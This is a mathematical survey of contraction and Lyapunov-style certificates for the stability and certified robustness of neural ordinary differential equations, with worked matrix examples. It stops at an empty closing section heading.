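# Contraction and Lyapunov certificates for neural ordinary differential equations

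## Neural ODEs, flowpipes and the idea of a stability certificate

A neural ordinary differential equation, or neural ODE, is a machine-learning model that computes its output by solving a differential equation from an input state. A neural network supplies the right-hand side of the equation, the *vector field*, which gives the velocity at each state. Training adjusts the network's weights until the trajectories fit the data.

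Chen, Rubanova and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, arrived at the model from residual networks, in which each layer adds a correction to a hidden state: $h_{k+1} = h_k + f(h_k, \theta_k)$. That formula is also one step of Euler's method, the simplest numerical scheme for differential equations. More layers and smaller steps lead in the limit to

$$\dot h(t) = f(h(t), t, \theta), \qquad 0 \le t \le T,$$

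and the state $h(T)$ takes the place of the last layer's output. A numerical solver computes it. On MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits, Chen and colleagues replaced six residual blocks with one differential equation. The test error was 0.42%, against 0.41% for the residual network, with roughly a third of the parameters.

The *flow map* $\phi_T$ takes an initial state to the state at time $T$. It has as many outputs as inputs, but a digit classifier has to turn 784 pixels into ten scores, so a neural ODE classifier has three parts. *Approximation properties of neural ODEs* (De Marinis, Murari and colleagues, 2025) studies a form in which an encoder $A_1x + b_1$ maps the input $x$ to the initial state, the flow map takes that state to a final state $h$, and an output layer $A_2h + b_2$ turns $h$ into *logits*, one score per class. The predicted class is the one with the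 largest logit.

In control, the state describes a physical system, such as the tilt and speed of a balancing vehicle. A network takes the state as input and outputs a motor command. Substituting the network into the known equations of motion gives a single differential equation, the closed-loop system, which is also a neural ODE. Huang, Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues (2022) treat a planar Segway this way in *FI-ODE*. Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues (2022) point out in *Reachability Analysis of a General Class of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* that only the final state matters for a classifier, which runs to a fixed time $T$, usually 1, whereas the whole trajectory matters for a dynamical system.

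For a classifier, the property to verify is robustness, which means that every input within a distance $\varepsilon$ of a given input $x$ receives the same class as $x$. For a controller, it is *forward invariance*, which means that every trajectory that starts in a given set of safe states stays in that set. Robustness compares a trajectory with its neighbours at one moment, while invariance compares each trajectory with a fixed set at all moments. Both properties involve infinitely many starting points, so a single simulation can disprove them but no finite number of simulations can prove them.

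### Flowpipes and the wrapping effect

The usual way to cover all starting points at once is to push a whole set through the equation:

1. Enclose the initial set in a simple shape, such as a box with sides parallel to the axes.
2. Choose a short time step, and find a rough box that contains every trajectory from the current box for the whole of that step.
3. Advance the current box to the end of the step with the first terms of a Taylor series in time, then widen the result by a bound on the terms left out. The rough box makes that bound computable.
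4. Start again from the widened box, until the steps reach $T$.

According to Zhang and Yap (2026), in *Covers for Initial Value Problem*, most solvers with guaranteed error bounds alternate between the second and third of these operations. The resulting chain of boxes is called a *flowpipe*. If the output layer maps the last box entirely into the region where the logit of the correct class is largest, the classifier is robust on the initial set. If no box in the chain touches an unsafe state, the controller is safe up to time $T$. If a box does touch one, the result is inconclusive. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues describe their method as sound but incomplete because the computed set contains every reachable state but may also contain states that no trajectory reaches.

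Those extra states can multiply from step to step. The equations $\dot x = y$, $\dot y = -x$ rotate the plane about the origin without stretching it, so a square of width 0.1 turns but keeps its size. However, the axis-parallel box around a square turned by 45 degrees is wider than the square by a factor of $\sqrt 2$, and the next step starts from that wider box. Zhang and Yap calculate that after eight such steps, one full turn, the box is 1.6 wide, while the true set is back where it began and still 0.1 wide. This growth is called the *wrapping effect*, and it can occur even in damped systems. *Affine Iterations and Wrapping Effect* (2022) treats iterations in which every true sequence converges to a single point but the computed boxes grow without limit, because interval arithmetic in effect replaces the entries of the matrix by their absolute values.

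Better solvers keep track of how the set has turned, which removes the growth in the rotation example. Curved sets are harder to enclose. The equations $\dot x = 0$, $\dot y = x^2$ bend a straight segment into a parabola, and any convex enclosure must include the region between the parabola and the chord joining its ends. For the segment from $-1$ to $1$ at time 1, Zhang and Yap calculate that every convex enclosure contains a point 0.618 away from the nearest reachable state, even if the solver makes no numerical error. Many small boxes can follow the curve instead, but Zhang and Yap's algorithm needed 46,421 of them for a tolerance of 0.02 in two dimensions. With a neural network in the loop, the solver must compose an enclosure for the network with one for the physics. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) reports that composing them directly often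 made the errors compound quickly.

Some of the difficulty is inherent in the problem rather than caused by the boxes. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) studies the exact version of the question for a network applied repeatedly to its own output. A neural ODE with constant weights takes this form when discretised with Euler's method. At a width of only four neurons, the problem goes from polynomial time through the classes NP and NEXP to undecidability as the limit on the number of steps is relaxed. The paper leaves open the possibility that restricting the dynamics or the parameters would make the problem tractable again, and stability is one such restriction on the dynamics.

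### Lipschitz constants and the certified radius

A single number, the *Lipschitz constant*, is enough to certify robustness without computing any enclosure. It is the largest factor by which a function can multiply the distance between two inputs. Distances here are Euclidean.

Suppose a classifier assigns $x$ to class $y$, and the logit of $y$ exceeds the logit of some other class $j$ by a margin $m_j$. Let $L_j$ be a Lipschitz constant of the difference between these two logits, as a function of the input. A perturbation $\delta$ then changes the difference by at most $L_j\|\delta\|$, so class $j$ cannot overtake class $y$ while $\|\delta\| < m_j/L_j$. Taking the worst competitor gives the *certified radius*

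$$r(x) = \min_{j \ne y} \frac{m_j}{L_j}.$$

*Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) uses the radius in this form. Often we have only a Lipschitz constant $K$ for the whole vector of logits. The difference of two logits can change at most $\sqrt 2$ times as fast as the vector, so we can replace $L_j$ with $\sqrt 2 K$. This version goes back to *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku and colleagues, 2018).

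*Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of the field, stresses that a network can separate two classes by a wide margin at $x$ and lose all of that margin a short distance away, so the margin alone is not evidence of robustness. The certificate also needs the network's Lipschitz constant, which is NP-hard to compute exactly. *LiST* (2026) describes the usual substitute, an upper bound that multiplies the constants of the layers. Overestimating the constant can only make the radius too small, so the radius is still a lower bound on the distance to the nearest misclassified input.

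For a neural ODE classifier the product has three factors:

$$K \le \|A_2\| \cdot \mathrm{Lip}(\phi_T) \cdot \|A_1\|.$$

The two matrix norms take a routine calculation. Everything turns on the flow map.

### The Grönwall bound

The textbook estimate for the flow map uses only the Lipschitz constant $L$ of the vector field. Take two solutions $x(t)$ and $z(t)$ of the same equation and let $d(t) = \|x(t) - z(t)\|$ be the distance between them. The proof in Howard (1998), *The Gronwall Inequality*, runs as follows. The distance cannot grow faster than the two points move relative to each other, so

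$$\dot d \le \|f(x) - f(z)\| \le L\,d.$$

Multiplying by $e^{-Lt}$ and rearranging gives $\frac{d}{dt}\left(e^{-Lt}d\right) \le 0$. The quantity in brackets never increases, hence

$$d(T) \le e^{LT}\, d(0).$$

The flow map has Lipschitz constant at most $\exp(LT)$. A version of this inequality, mathlib's *Grönwall's inequality*, has been proved in Lean, a proof assistant that checks each step by computer. The bound can be large enough to make the certified radius very small. With $L = 3$ and $T = 2$, it is $e^6$, about 403. If both matrix norms are 1 and the smallest margin is 2, the certified radius is $2/(403\sqrt 2)$, or 0.0035. If the flow map's constant were 1, the same margin would certify a radius of 1.41.

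The factor can never fall below 1, because $L$ is never negative. The vector fields $f$ and $-f$ have the same Lipschitz constant, and $-f$ runs the trajectories of $f$ backwards. If one draws states together, the other drives them apart, and a bound that depends only on $L$ must hold for both. For example, over two units of time, $\dot x = -3x$ shrinks every distance to about 0.25% of its initial value, while $\dot x = 3x$ magnifies it 403 times. Grönwall's bound is 403 in both cases because it doesn't account for damping, however strong.

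The Lipschitz bound is also loose for rotation, which has $L = 1$ and preserves all distances. Over one full turn, the bound is $e^{2\pi}$, about 535. It is loose because the first inequality in the proof keeps only the magnitude of the two points' relative velocity and discards its direction. Maidens and Arcak (2015), in *Reachability Analysis of Nonlinear Systems Using Matrix Measures*, note that Lipschitz bounds on reachable sets necessarily diverge exponentially as the time horizon grows. They instead use the logarithmic norm, the largest instantaneous growth rate of distance, which is negative when the system draws states together.

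### Checking the vector field instead of the trajectories

Keeping the direction of motion changes the rotation example completely. Let $V = x^2 + y^2$, the squared distance from the origin. Along any trajectory

$$\dot V = 2x\dot x + 2y\dot y = 2xy - 2yx = 0.$$

So every disc around the origin is forward invariant. The difference between two solutions obeys the same linear equation, so distances between trajectories also stay constant, and the flow map has Lipschitz constant exactly 1 for every $T$. This calculation is exact and involves no time steps. Over one turn, by contrast, naive boxes overestimated the width by a factor of 16, and Grönwall's bound allows distances to grow by a factor of 535.

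In general, the chain rule gives $\dot V = \nabla V(x) \cdot f(x)$ for a function $V$ of the state. The right-hand side depends only on the current state, so one can evaluate it anywhere without solving the equation. If it is at most zero at every state, $V$ never increases along a trajectory, so a trajectory that starts where $V \le c$ remains there. A nonnegative function with this property is a *Lyapunov function*, and the set where $V \le c$ is one of its *sublevel sets*. To prove robustness, one applies the same reasoning to the distance between two trajectories, which leads to an inequality on how the velocity varies between neighbouring states. A stability certificate is an inequality of either kind, proved for all the states it has to cover.

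Huang and colleagues compare checking trajectories with checking a condition on the vector field. Checking trajectories requires integrating the equation up to some finite time $T$, and a trajectory still inside the set at $T$ may leave it later. A condition on the vector field is not limited to a finite time. To prove invariance, it is enough to check the condition on the boundary of the set, since a trajectory would have to cross the boundary to leave.

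The inequality must hold at every state, and there are infinitely many. Sometimes the form of the network guarantees this for any choice of weights. Otherwise a program has to evaluate the inequality at finitely many points and bound how much it can change between them. The condition is also sufficient but not necessary, so a safe network may fail it for every $V$ anyone has tried. Ordinary trained networks tend not to be contracting unless they are made to be. The unconstrained classifiers that De Marinis and colleagues examined all had positive growth-rate bounds. In practice, the method mostly applies to networks designed or trained to satisfy the inequality.

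### Certificates and attacks

A certificate covers every perturbation in a stated set, whereas much of the evidence for robust networks comes from attacks, which are algorithms that search for a small change that flips the class. Researchers report how often the network withstands the attack. A successful attack refutes robustness at that input, but a failed one may only mean that the search was poor. Huang and colleagues remark that impressive empirical robustness often collapses under stronger attacks. *Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized NeuralODEs Might be from Obfuscated Gradients* (2020) warns that some neural ODEs might look robust only because their gradients give an attack no useful direction, while the damaging inputs are still there. Similarly, driving the violation of a Lyapunov inequality to zero on a finite sample of states in training does not prove that the inequality holds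 between them.

De Marinis and colleagues analyse an MNIST classifier that correctly classifies 97.67% of unmodified test images. Under the Fast Gradient Sign Method, a simple attack that shifts every pixel by the same small amount in the direction that increases the loss, accuracy falls to 92.05% at a shift of 0.02, 49.54% at 0.06 and 6.20% at 0.12. A stronger attack could lower accuracy further at the same shift sizes, so these figures are upper bounds on the accuracy the network can guarantee. For the same model, a logarithmic-norm estimate bounds the flow map's Lipschitz constant by about 104.6. With encoder and output norms of 1, a margin of 1 between the top two logits then certifies that the class stays the same within a Euclidean radius of about 0.007. The distance at which a given image changes class lies between its certified radius and the smallest perturbation that any attack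 has found. Better attacks can reduce the upper bound on this distance, while a wider margin or a smaller proven Lipschitz constant would raise the lower bound.

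## Contraction and the logarithmic norm

The *logarithmic norm*, also known as the matrix measure, takes account of the direction of relative motion, which Grönwall's bound ignores. For a square matrix $A$ it is

$$\mu(A) = \lim_{h \to 0^+} \frac{\|I + hA\| - 1}{h}.$$

Multiplying by $I + hA$ takes one Euler step of length $h$ for the linear equation $\dot x = Ax$. The norm of this matrix is the largest factor by which the step can multiply the distance between two points. Subtracting 1 and dividing by $h$ turns this factor into a growth rate. For $A = -I$, the step multiplies every distance by $1 - h$, so $\mu(-I) = -1$, while the ordinary norm of $-I$ is 1. The logarithmic norm is not a norm, since it can be negative.

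Germund Dahlquist introduced the logarithmic norm in a 1958 thesis, and Sergei Lozinskii did so independently at about the same time. Both wanted error bounds for numerical solutions of differential equations. According to *The logarithmic norm. History and modern theory* (Söderlind, 2006), Dahlquist's inequalities distinguished between integrating forwards and backwards in time, which a Lipschitz constant cannot do.

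### Formulas for three norms

The 1-norm of a vector is the sum of the absolute values of its coordinates, the 2-norm is its Euclidean length, and the infinity norm is its largest coordinate in absolute value. Higham (2022), in *What Is the Logarithmic Norm?*, derives the matching logarithmic norms. For a real matrix they are

$$\mu_1(A) = \max_j \Big(a_{jj} + \sum_{i \ne j} |a_{ij}|\Big), \qquad \mu_\infty(A) = \max_i \Big(a_{ii} + \sum_{j \ne i} |a_{ij}|\Big),$$

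$$\mu_2(A) = \lambda_{\max}\Big(\frac{A + A^\top}{2}\Big),$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue.

The infinity norm of a matrix is its largest row sum of absolute values. Row $i$ of $I + hA$ has the sum $|1 + ha_{ii}| + h\sum_{j\ne i}|a_{ij}|$. When $h$ is small enough, $1 + ha_{ii}$ is positive and equals its absolute value, so subtracting 1 and dividing by $h$ gives $a_{ii} + \sum_{j\ne i}|a_{ij}|$, in which $a_{ii}$ keeps its sign. A large negative diagonal entry therefore lowers the logarithmic norm but raises the ordinary norm. The formula for $\mu_1$ is the same with columns in place of rows.

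In the Euclidean case, $\|I + hA\|^2$ is the largest eigenvalue of $I + h(A + A^\top) + h^2A^\top A$. The last term vanishes in the limit and the square root halves the middle one, so $\mu_2(A)$ is the largest eigenvalue of the symmetric part $(A + A^\top)/2$. The antisymmetric part has no effect because it rotates vectors without changing their length. For the rotation $\dot x = y$, $\dot y = -x$, the symmetric part is zero, so $\mu_2 = 0$, which agrees with the earlier finding that all distances stay constant. The infinity logarithmic norm of the same matrix is 1, because the largest coordinate of a rotating point can briefly grow at that rate.

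Every logarithmic norm lies between the largest real part of the eigenvalues of $A$ and the ordinary norm $\|A\|$. Higham gives a six-by-six example in which the largest eigenvalue is $-4.55$, while $\mu_1 = -4.5$, $\mu_2 = -4.24$ and $\mu_\infty = -3$. All three prove that solutions decay, but they guarantee different rates. Kozachkov and Slotine (2022), in *Matrix Measure Flows*, explain why logarithmic norms are useful for nonlinear networks. Eigenvalues at an equilibrium describe only what happens nearby, and ordinary norms give global results that are often too conservative. Logarithmic norms give less conservative global results.

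### The contraction theorem

For a nonlinear equation $\dot x = f(x)$, the Jacobian $Df(x)$ takes the place of $A$. Its entries are the partial derivatives of the velocity with respect to the state. Let $C$ be a convex, forward-invariant region, and suppose $\mu(Df(x)) \le c$ at every state $x$ in $C$. Then any two trajectories that start in $C$ satisfy

$$\|x(t) - y(t)\| \le e^{ct}\,\|x(0) - y(0)\|.$$

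The proof below follows Davydov, Jafarpour and Bullo (2021), in *Non-Euclidean Contraction Theory for Robust Nonlinear Stability*, and works for any norm.

1. Let $v = x - y$. Integrating the Jacobian along the straight segment from $y$ to $x$ gives the difference between the two velocities:
$$\dot v = f(x) - f(y) = A(t)\,v, \qquad A(t) = \int_0^1 Df(y + sv)\,ds.$$
2. The logarithmic norm of a sum is at most the sum of the logarithmic norms, and the same holds for averages. Since $A(t)$ is an average of Jacobians, $\mu(A(t)) \le c$.
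3. After a short time $h$, the difference is $v(t+h) = (I + hA(t))\,v(t)$ plus an error that shrinks faster than $h$. Taking norms, subtracting $\|v(t)\|$, dividing by $h$ and letting $h$ fall to zero gives
$$\frac{d}{dt}\|v\| \le \mu(A(t))\,\|v\| \le c\,\|v\|.$$
4. Hence $e^{-ct}\|v(t)\|$ never increases, and the theorem follows.

The infinity norm has corners where the ordinary derivative in step 3 does not exist. An upper one-sided derivative replaces it there, and the rest of the argument stays the same.

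The last step is Grönwall's argument again. The bound improves because step 3 uses $\mu(A(t))$ where the earlier proof used $\|A(t)\|$. If $c$ is negative, the system is *contracting* with contraction rate $|c|$, and the flow map multiplies every distance by at most $e^{-|c|T}$. For $\dot x = -3x$ over two units of time, the theorem gives the exact factor $e^{-6}$, about 0.0025, while Grönwall's bound was about 403.

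Step 1 uses convexity to ensure that the segment between the two states lies in the region where the bound on the Jacobian holds. *Contraction analysis of switched systems* (di Bernardo, Liuzza and Russo, 2011) treats non-convex regions. If every two points in the region can be joined by a curve inside it that is at most $K$ times as long as the straight-line distance between them, the theorem holds with an extra factor $K$ on the right-hand side. In a plane with a round hole, the ratio of these lengths is largest for points at opposite ends of a diameter of the hole, which gives $K = \pi/2$.

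Invariance matters because the inequality in step 3 has to hold at every moment up to $t$. For example, $\dot x = 1 + x^2$ has Jacobian $2x$. The region $x \le 0$ is convex and has $c = 0$, so the distance between two trajectories cannot grow while both stay there, but trajectories leave this region. Two trajectories that start close together near $-1$ are half as far apart when they reach 0, and 2.5 times as far apart as at the start when they are near $x = 2$. If the bound on the Jacobian holds for every possible state, there is no need to check convexity or invariance.

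Davydov, Jafarpour and Bullo also prove the converse, so for a fixed norm the Jacobian condition is necessary as well as sufficient. If all pairs of trajectories in an open region of this kind satisfy the inequality at all times, then $\mu(Df(x)) \le c$ throughout the region. A finite-time flow map can still have a smaller Lipschitz constant than $e^{cT}$, because $c$ is the largest growth rate anywhere and trajectories need not stay where the rate is largest.

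Aminzare and Sontag (2014), in *Contraction methods for nonlinear systems*, trace contraction analysis to work by D. C. Lewis in the 1940s. Control theorists took it up widely after Winfried Lohmiller and Jean-Jacques Slotine published *On contraction analysis for non-linear systems* in 1998. The test is attractive partly because it can be applied without knowing where trajectories end up. A conventional Lyapunov function measures progress towards a particular equilibrium, which usually has to be found first. Contraction compares trajectories with one another, which makes it a strong form of incremental stability.

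### Weighted norms and overshoot

A system can be contracting in one norm and not in another. Aminzare and Sontag give a biochemical example, in which a molecule binds to a partner and also degrades. Its Jacobian is

$$\begin{pmatrix} -\delta - a & b \\ a & -b \end{pmatrix},$$

where $\delta > 0$ is the degradation rate, and $a \ge 0$ and $b > 0$ vary with the concentrations. The column values are $-\delta$ and 0, so $\mu_1 = 0$ and the 1-norm just fails to prove contraction. Multiplying the second coordinate by a number slightly above 1 makes both values negative. Aminzare and Sontag show that no rescaling of the coordinates achieves this for the 2-norm, the infinity norm or any other $p$-norm with $p > 1$.

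Rescaling is a special case of a *weighted norm* $\|x\|_R = \|Rx\|$, where $R$ is a fixed invertible matrix. Its logarithmic norm is $\mu_R(A) = \mu(RAR^{-1})$. A linear system is contracting in some weighted Euclidean norm whenever all eigenvalues of its matrix have negative real parts. In a nonlinear system, the same $R$ has to work for the Jacobians at all states, and such an $R$ may not exist.

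The robustness certificate concerns distances in the original norm, and converting back costs a factor. Since $\|v\| \le \|R^{-1}\|\,\|Rv\|$ and $\|Rv\| \le \|R\|\,\|v\|$,

$$\|v(t)\| \le \|R\|\,\|R^{-1}\|\,e^{ct}\,\|v(0)\|.$$

The factor $\|R\|\,\|R^{-1}\|$ is the condition number of $R$. For a diagonal $R$, it is the largest weight divided by the smallest, in absolute value. It allows for overshoot, in which the original distance grows at first even though the weighted distance shrinks from the start.

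Consider the matrix

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 10 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Both eigenvalues are $-1$, so every solution of $\dot x = Ax$ decays to zero, but $\mu_2(A) = 4$. With $R = \mathrm{diag}(1, 20)$, the off-diagonal entry 10 becomes 0.5 and the logarithmic norm falls to $-0.75$. The flow map at time $T$ therefore has a Euclidean Lipschitz constant of at most $20e^{-0.75T}$. At $T = 1$ this bound is 9.4, much better than the unweighted bound $e^4 \approx 55$, though the true value is 3.7. Below about $T = 0.63$, the unweighted bound is smaller. If a system runs indefinitely, the exponential decay eventually outweighs any fixed overshoot factor. A classifier that stops at $T = 1$ leaves little time for that decay, so a badly conditioned weight can cancel much of the benefit of contraction.

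Part of the cost is avoidable. For the classifier with encoder matrix $A_1$ and output matrix $A_2$, we can include the weight in the outer layers:

$$K \le \|A_2R^{-1}\|\; e^{cT}\; \|RA_1\|.$$

This product is never larger than the one with the full condition number, and it is smaller when the encoder hardly uses the heavily weighted directions.

Lohmiller and Slotine also allowed the weight to depend on the state. A symmetric matrix $M(x)$ with positive eigenvalues assigns the length $\sqrt{\delta^\top M(x)\,\delta}$ to a tiny displacement $\delta$ at $x$. The distance between two states is then the length of the shortest path between them. Writing $J$ for the Jacobian and $\dot M$ for the rate at which $M$ changes along a trajectory, the condition is

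$$J^\top M + MJ + \dot M \preceq -2\lambda M,$$

where $X \preceq Y$ means that $Y - X$ has no negative eigenvalues. Distances in this metric shrink at the rate $\lambda$. If the eigenvalues of $M(x)$ always lie between $m_1$ and $m_2$, the overshoot in Euclidean distance is at most $\sqrt{m_2/m_1}$. A state-dependent metric can prove contraction where no constant weight does, but finding one means searching over matrix-valued functions instead of single matrices. A constant $M$ makes $\dot M$ vanish and leads back to a weighted Euclidean norm.

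### A network with one layer

The theorem becomes concrete for the neural ODE

$$\dot x = -x + \sigma(Wx + b),$$

where $\sigma$ applies a scalar activation function to each coordinate and the slope of that function always lies between 0 and 1. ReLU, tanh and the logistic sigmoid all qualify. The equation is known as a firing-rate network because, as Bullo, Coogan and colleagues explain in *Advances in Contraction Theory for Robust Optimization, Control, and Neural Computation*, its state can represent the firing rates of neurons when the activation is nonnegative.

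By the chain rule, the Jacobian is $-I + DW$, where $D$ is the diagonal matrix of the current slopes $d_1, \dots, d_n$. These slopes change with the state, so a certificate has to cover every $D$ with entries in $[0, 1]$. ReLU is not differentiable at zero, but Davydov, Proskurnikov and Bullo (2021) prove in *Non-Euclidean Contraction Analysis of Continuous-Time Neural Networks* that checking the Jacobian at almost every state is enough.

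Write $r_i = w_{ii} + \sum_{j \ne i}|w_{ij}|$ for the quantity that row $i$ contributes to $\mu_\infty(W)$. Multiplying $W$ by $D$ scales all of row $i$ by the same factor $d_i$, so

$$\mu_\infty(-I + DW) = -1 + \max_i d_i r_i \le -1 + \max\{0,\, \mu_\infty(W)\}.$$

The slopes have dropped out of the bound. The network is contracting whenever $\mu_\infty(W) < 1$, whichever neurons are active and whatever $b$ is.

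The Euclidean norm has no such shortcut. Take

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} -2 & 1.5 \\ 1 & -1.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Both rows have $r_i = -0.5$, so $\mu_\infty(W) = -0.5$. The symmetric part of $W$ has largest eigenvalue $-0.475$, so $\mu_2(W)$ looks nearly as good. The difference appears when one neuron is inactive:

| Slopes $D$ | $\mu_\infty(DW)$ | $\mu_2(DW)$ |
|---|---|---|
| diag(1, 1) | −0.5 | −0.475 |
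| diag(1, 0) | 0 | +0.25 |
| diag(0, 1) | 0 | +0.15 |
| diag(0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

With $D = \mathrm{diag}(1, 0)$, the second row of $DW$ is zero. This removes the damping term $-1.5$, but half of the first row's entry 1.5 remains in each off-diagonal position of the symmetric part. As a result, $\mu_2(DW)$ is positive even though $\mu_2(W)$ and $\mu_2(0)$ are both at most zero. In the infinity norm, each row's value depends only on that row, so multiplying the row by a factor between 0 and 1 can raise a negative value to 0 but no higher.

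For this $W$, the Euclidean test still passes because the leak term $-x$ lowers the worst value to $-1 + 0.25 = -0.75$. If we multiply $W$ by 5, the worst value becomes $-1 + 1.25 = +0.25$ and the unweighted Euclidean test fails, although $\mu_2(5W)$ is about $-2.4$. The infinity-norm bound stays at $-1$.

The logarithmic norm guarantees that distances shrink to at most 37% of their initial value by $T = 1$, while an ordinary norm gives a far weaker bound. The infinity norm of the original $W$ is $2 + 1.5 = 3.5$, because it uses the absolute value of the damping entry $-2$. Replacing $\mu_\infty(DW)$ with $\|W\|_\infty$ therefore allows growth at the rate $-1 + 3.5 = 2.5$, or a factor of 12 by $T = 1$. Grönwall's bound uses the Lipschitz constant of the whole vector field, which can reach 4.5, and allows a factor of 90 over the same time.

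Jafarpour, Davydov and colleagues (2021) point out in *Robust Implicit Networks via Non-Euclidean Contractions* that the set of matrices with $\mu(W) \le 1$ is unbounded and contains the bounded set with $\|W\| \le 1$. Training under the condition on $\mu(W)$ can therefore use large weights, as long as negative diagonal entries balance them. Jafarpour and colleagues use this weaker condition for deep equilibrium networks, whose output solves $x = \sigma(Wx + b)$ and is therefore an equilibrium of the differential equation above.

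### The main conditions and the best weights

Davydov and colleagues treat the more general equation $\dot x = -\Gamma x + \sigma(Wx + b)$, where $\Gamma$ is diagonal with nonnegative entries and the activation slopes lie between $s_1$ and $s_2$. The logarithmic norm is a convex function, so its maximum over all possible slopes occurs at a corner, where every neuron has slope $s_1$ or $s_2$. With $n$ neurons there are $2^n$ corners. For a diagonally weighted infinity norm, Davydov and colleagues prove that two of them suffice:

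$$c = \max\{\mu(-\Gamma + s_1W),\; \mu(-\Gamma + s_2W)\}.$$

If $W$ is invertible, this is the exact growth bound for the network in that norm. Otherwise the true value may be lower. A smaller maximum slope allows larger weights. For instance, the logistic sigmoid has slope at most 1/4, so with $\Gamma = I$, $\mu_\infty(W) < 4$ is enough for contraction.

Many networks pass only after a suitable choice of diagonal weights. Let $\eta_1, \dots, \eta_n$ be positive numbers, and measure a vector by its largest $|x_i|/\eta_i$. The row values become

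$$w_{ii} + \sum_{j \ne i} \frac{\eta_j}{\eta_i}|w_{ij}|.$$

To find the best $\eta$, let $\overline W$ be the matrix $W$ with its off-diagonal entries replaced by their absolute values. The weighted logarithmic norm is at most $\beta$ exactly when $\overline W\eta \le \beta\eta$ in every coordinate. For a fixed $\beta$ these inequalities are linear in $\eta$, so a linear program can check whether a solution exists. Bisection on $\beta$ then finds the smallest feasible value. With general slopes, the program includes one set of inequalities for each of the two corners.

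When the leak is the same for all neurons and the slopes are nonnegative, the best $\eta$ is the positive eigenvector of $\overline W$ for its largest eigenvalue, provided that every neuron influences every other, directly or through intermediate neurons. That eigenvalue is the smallest achievable $\beta$. With slopes in $[0, 1]$ and leak $-x$, the network is contracting in a diagonally weighted infinity norm if the eigenvalue is below 1.

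The two-neuron example has $\overline W = W$, with eigenvalues $-0.5$ and $-3$. The eigenvector for $-0.5$ is $(1, 1)$, so equal weights were already the best choice. By contrast,

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 4 \\ 0.1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

has $\mu_\infty(W) = 4$ and fails the unweighted test. The largest eigenvalue of $\overline W$ is $\sqrt{0.4}$, about 0.63, and the best weights have the ratio 6.3 to 1. The network is contracting at the rate 0.37, with an overshoot factor of 6.3 in the original infinity norm. At $T = 1$ these figures limit the growth of any distance to a factor of 4.4, while the unweighted bound is $e^3 \approx 20$.

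The row formula also implies that the certificate still holds after pruning, without a new proof. Deleting a connection between two neurons removes a nonnegative term from one row value, and deleting a neuron removes a row and a column. Neither change can increase the maximum row value.

For the related Hopfield network $\dot x = -x + W\sigma(x) + u$, the Jacobian is $-I + WD$. Because $D$ scales the columns of $W$, the 1-norm gives the simple test. Kozachkov and Slotine review earlier results for this equation with slopes up to 1. The condition $\mu_1(W) < 1$ guarantees contraction for any $W$, while $\mu_2(W) < 1$ was known to guarantee it only for symmetric $W$. For other matrices, $\mu_2(W) < 1$ was known to guarantee only a weaker property, convergence to a single equilibrium under constant input.

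### Where Euclidean weights do better

Taking absolute values discards the signs of the connections, and this can hide a stabilising effect. Consider two neurons that act on each other with opposite signs:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1.5 \\ -1.5 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The largest eigenvalue of $\overline W$ is 1.5, so no diagonally weighted infinity norm proves contraction. In the Euclidean norm, the two entries cancel when both neurons are fully active. The worst case is when only one neuron is active, which gives $\mu_2(DW) = 0.75$, so the network contracts at rate 0.25.

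With more neurons, checking every corner is impractical. Gokhale, Proskurnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Contracting Neural Networks*, replace the corners with a single matrix inequality. Let $\Delta x$ be the difference between two states and $\Delta\sigma$ the difference between the corresponding activations. Slopes in $[0, 1]$ imply that $\Delta\sigma_i$ has the same sign as $(W\Delta x)_i$ and is no larger in size, so

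$$\Delta\sigma_i\,\big((W\Delta x)_i - \Delta\sigma_i\big) \ge 0.$$

Multiplying these inequalities by positive numbers $q_i$ and combining them with the contraction condition for the norm $\sqrt{x^\top Px}$ gives

$$\begin{pmatrix} -2(1 - \rho)P & P + W^\top Q \\ P + QW & -2Q \end{pmatrix} \preceq 0,$$

where $Q$ is the diagonal matrix of the $q_i$ and $\rho$ is the contraction rate. Any $P$ and $Q$ that satisfy the inequality prove contraction for all allowed activations at once, and $W$ does not have to be symmetric.

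This test also recovers the earlier two-neuron example. With

$$Q = \mathrm{diag}(1, 1.5), \qquad P = -QW = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1.5 \\ -1.5 & 2.25 \end{pmatrix},$$

the off-diagonal blocks vanish and the inequality holds with $\rho = 1$. Dividing $Q$ by 5 gives the same result for $5W$, where the unweighted Euclidean test failed. The price is an overshoot factor of about 2.4 in Euclidean distance. The infinity norm proves the same rate without overshoot and without a search for $P$.

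Davydov and colleagues note that optimising Euclidean weights requires solving a semidefinite program at each bisection step, which is harder than solving a linear program of similar size. The difference in computation grows with the network, so the infinity-norm test, which needs less, is the better one to try first on a large network. If it fails, the Euclidean test may still succeed.

### Small changes to every input

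The infinity norm also matches common attacks such as the Fast Gradient Sign Method. Shifting every pixel by $\varepsilon$ is a perturbation of size $\varepsilon$ in the infinity norm, but for a 784-pixel MNIST image its Euclidean length is $\sqrt{784}\,\varepsilon = 28\varepsilon$. Jafarpour and colleagues warn that a network with a small Euclidean Lipschitz constant can still be very sensitive to small changes spread over the whole input. Converted to the infinity norm, the earlier MNIST classifier's certified Euclidean radius of 0.007 covers shifts of only 0.00025 per pixel.

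Computing the Lipschitz constants of the encoder, flow map and output layer directly in the infinity norm avoids the conversion. If their product is $K_\infty$, each logit changes by at most $K_\infty\varepsilon$, so the difference between two logits changes by at most $2K_\infty\varepsilon$. The predicted class stays the same if $\varepsilon$ is below the smallest margin divided by $2K_\infty$.

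How much this gains depends on both the encoder and the flow. An encoder row with 784 entries of 0.01 has an infinity-norm Lipschitz constant of 7.84, the same value obtained by converting from its Euclidean norm of 0.28. A row with a single entry of 0.28 has the same Euclidean norm, but its infinity-norm constant is only 0.28. To offset the dense row's factor of 7.84 by $T = 1$, the flow must contract at a rate of about 2.1, but the leak term $-x$ with slopes in $[0, 1]$ guarantees a rate of at most 1.

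## Which kind of stability implies robustness

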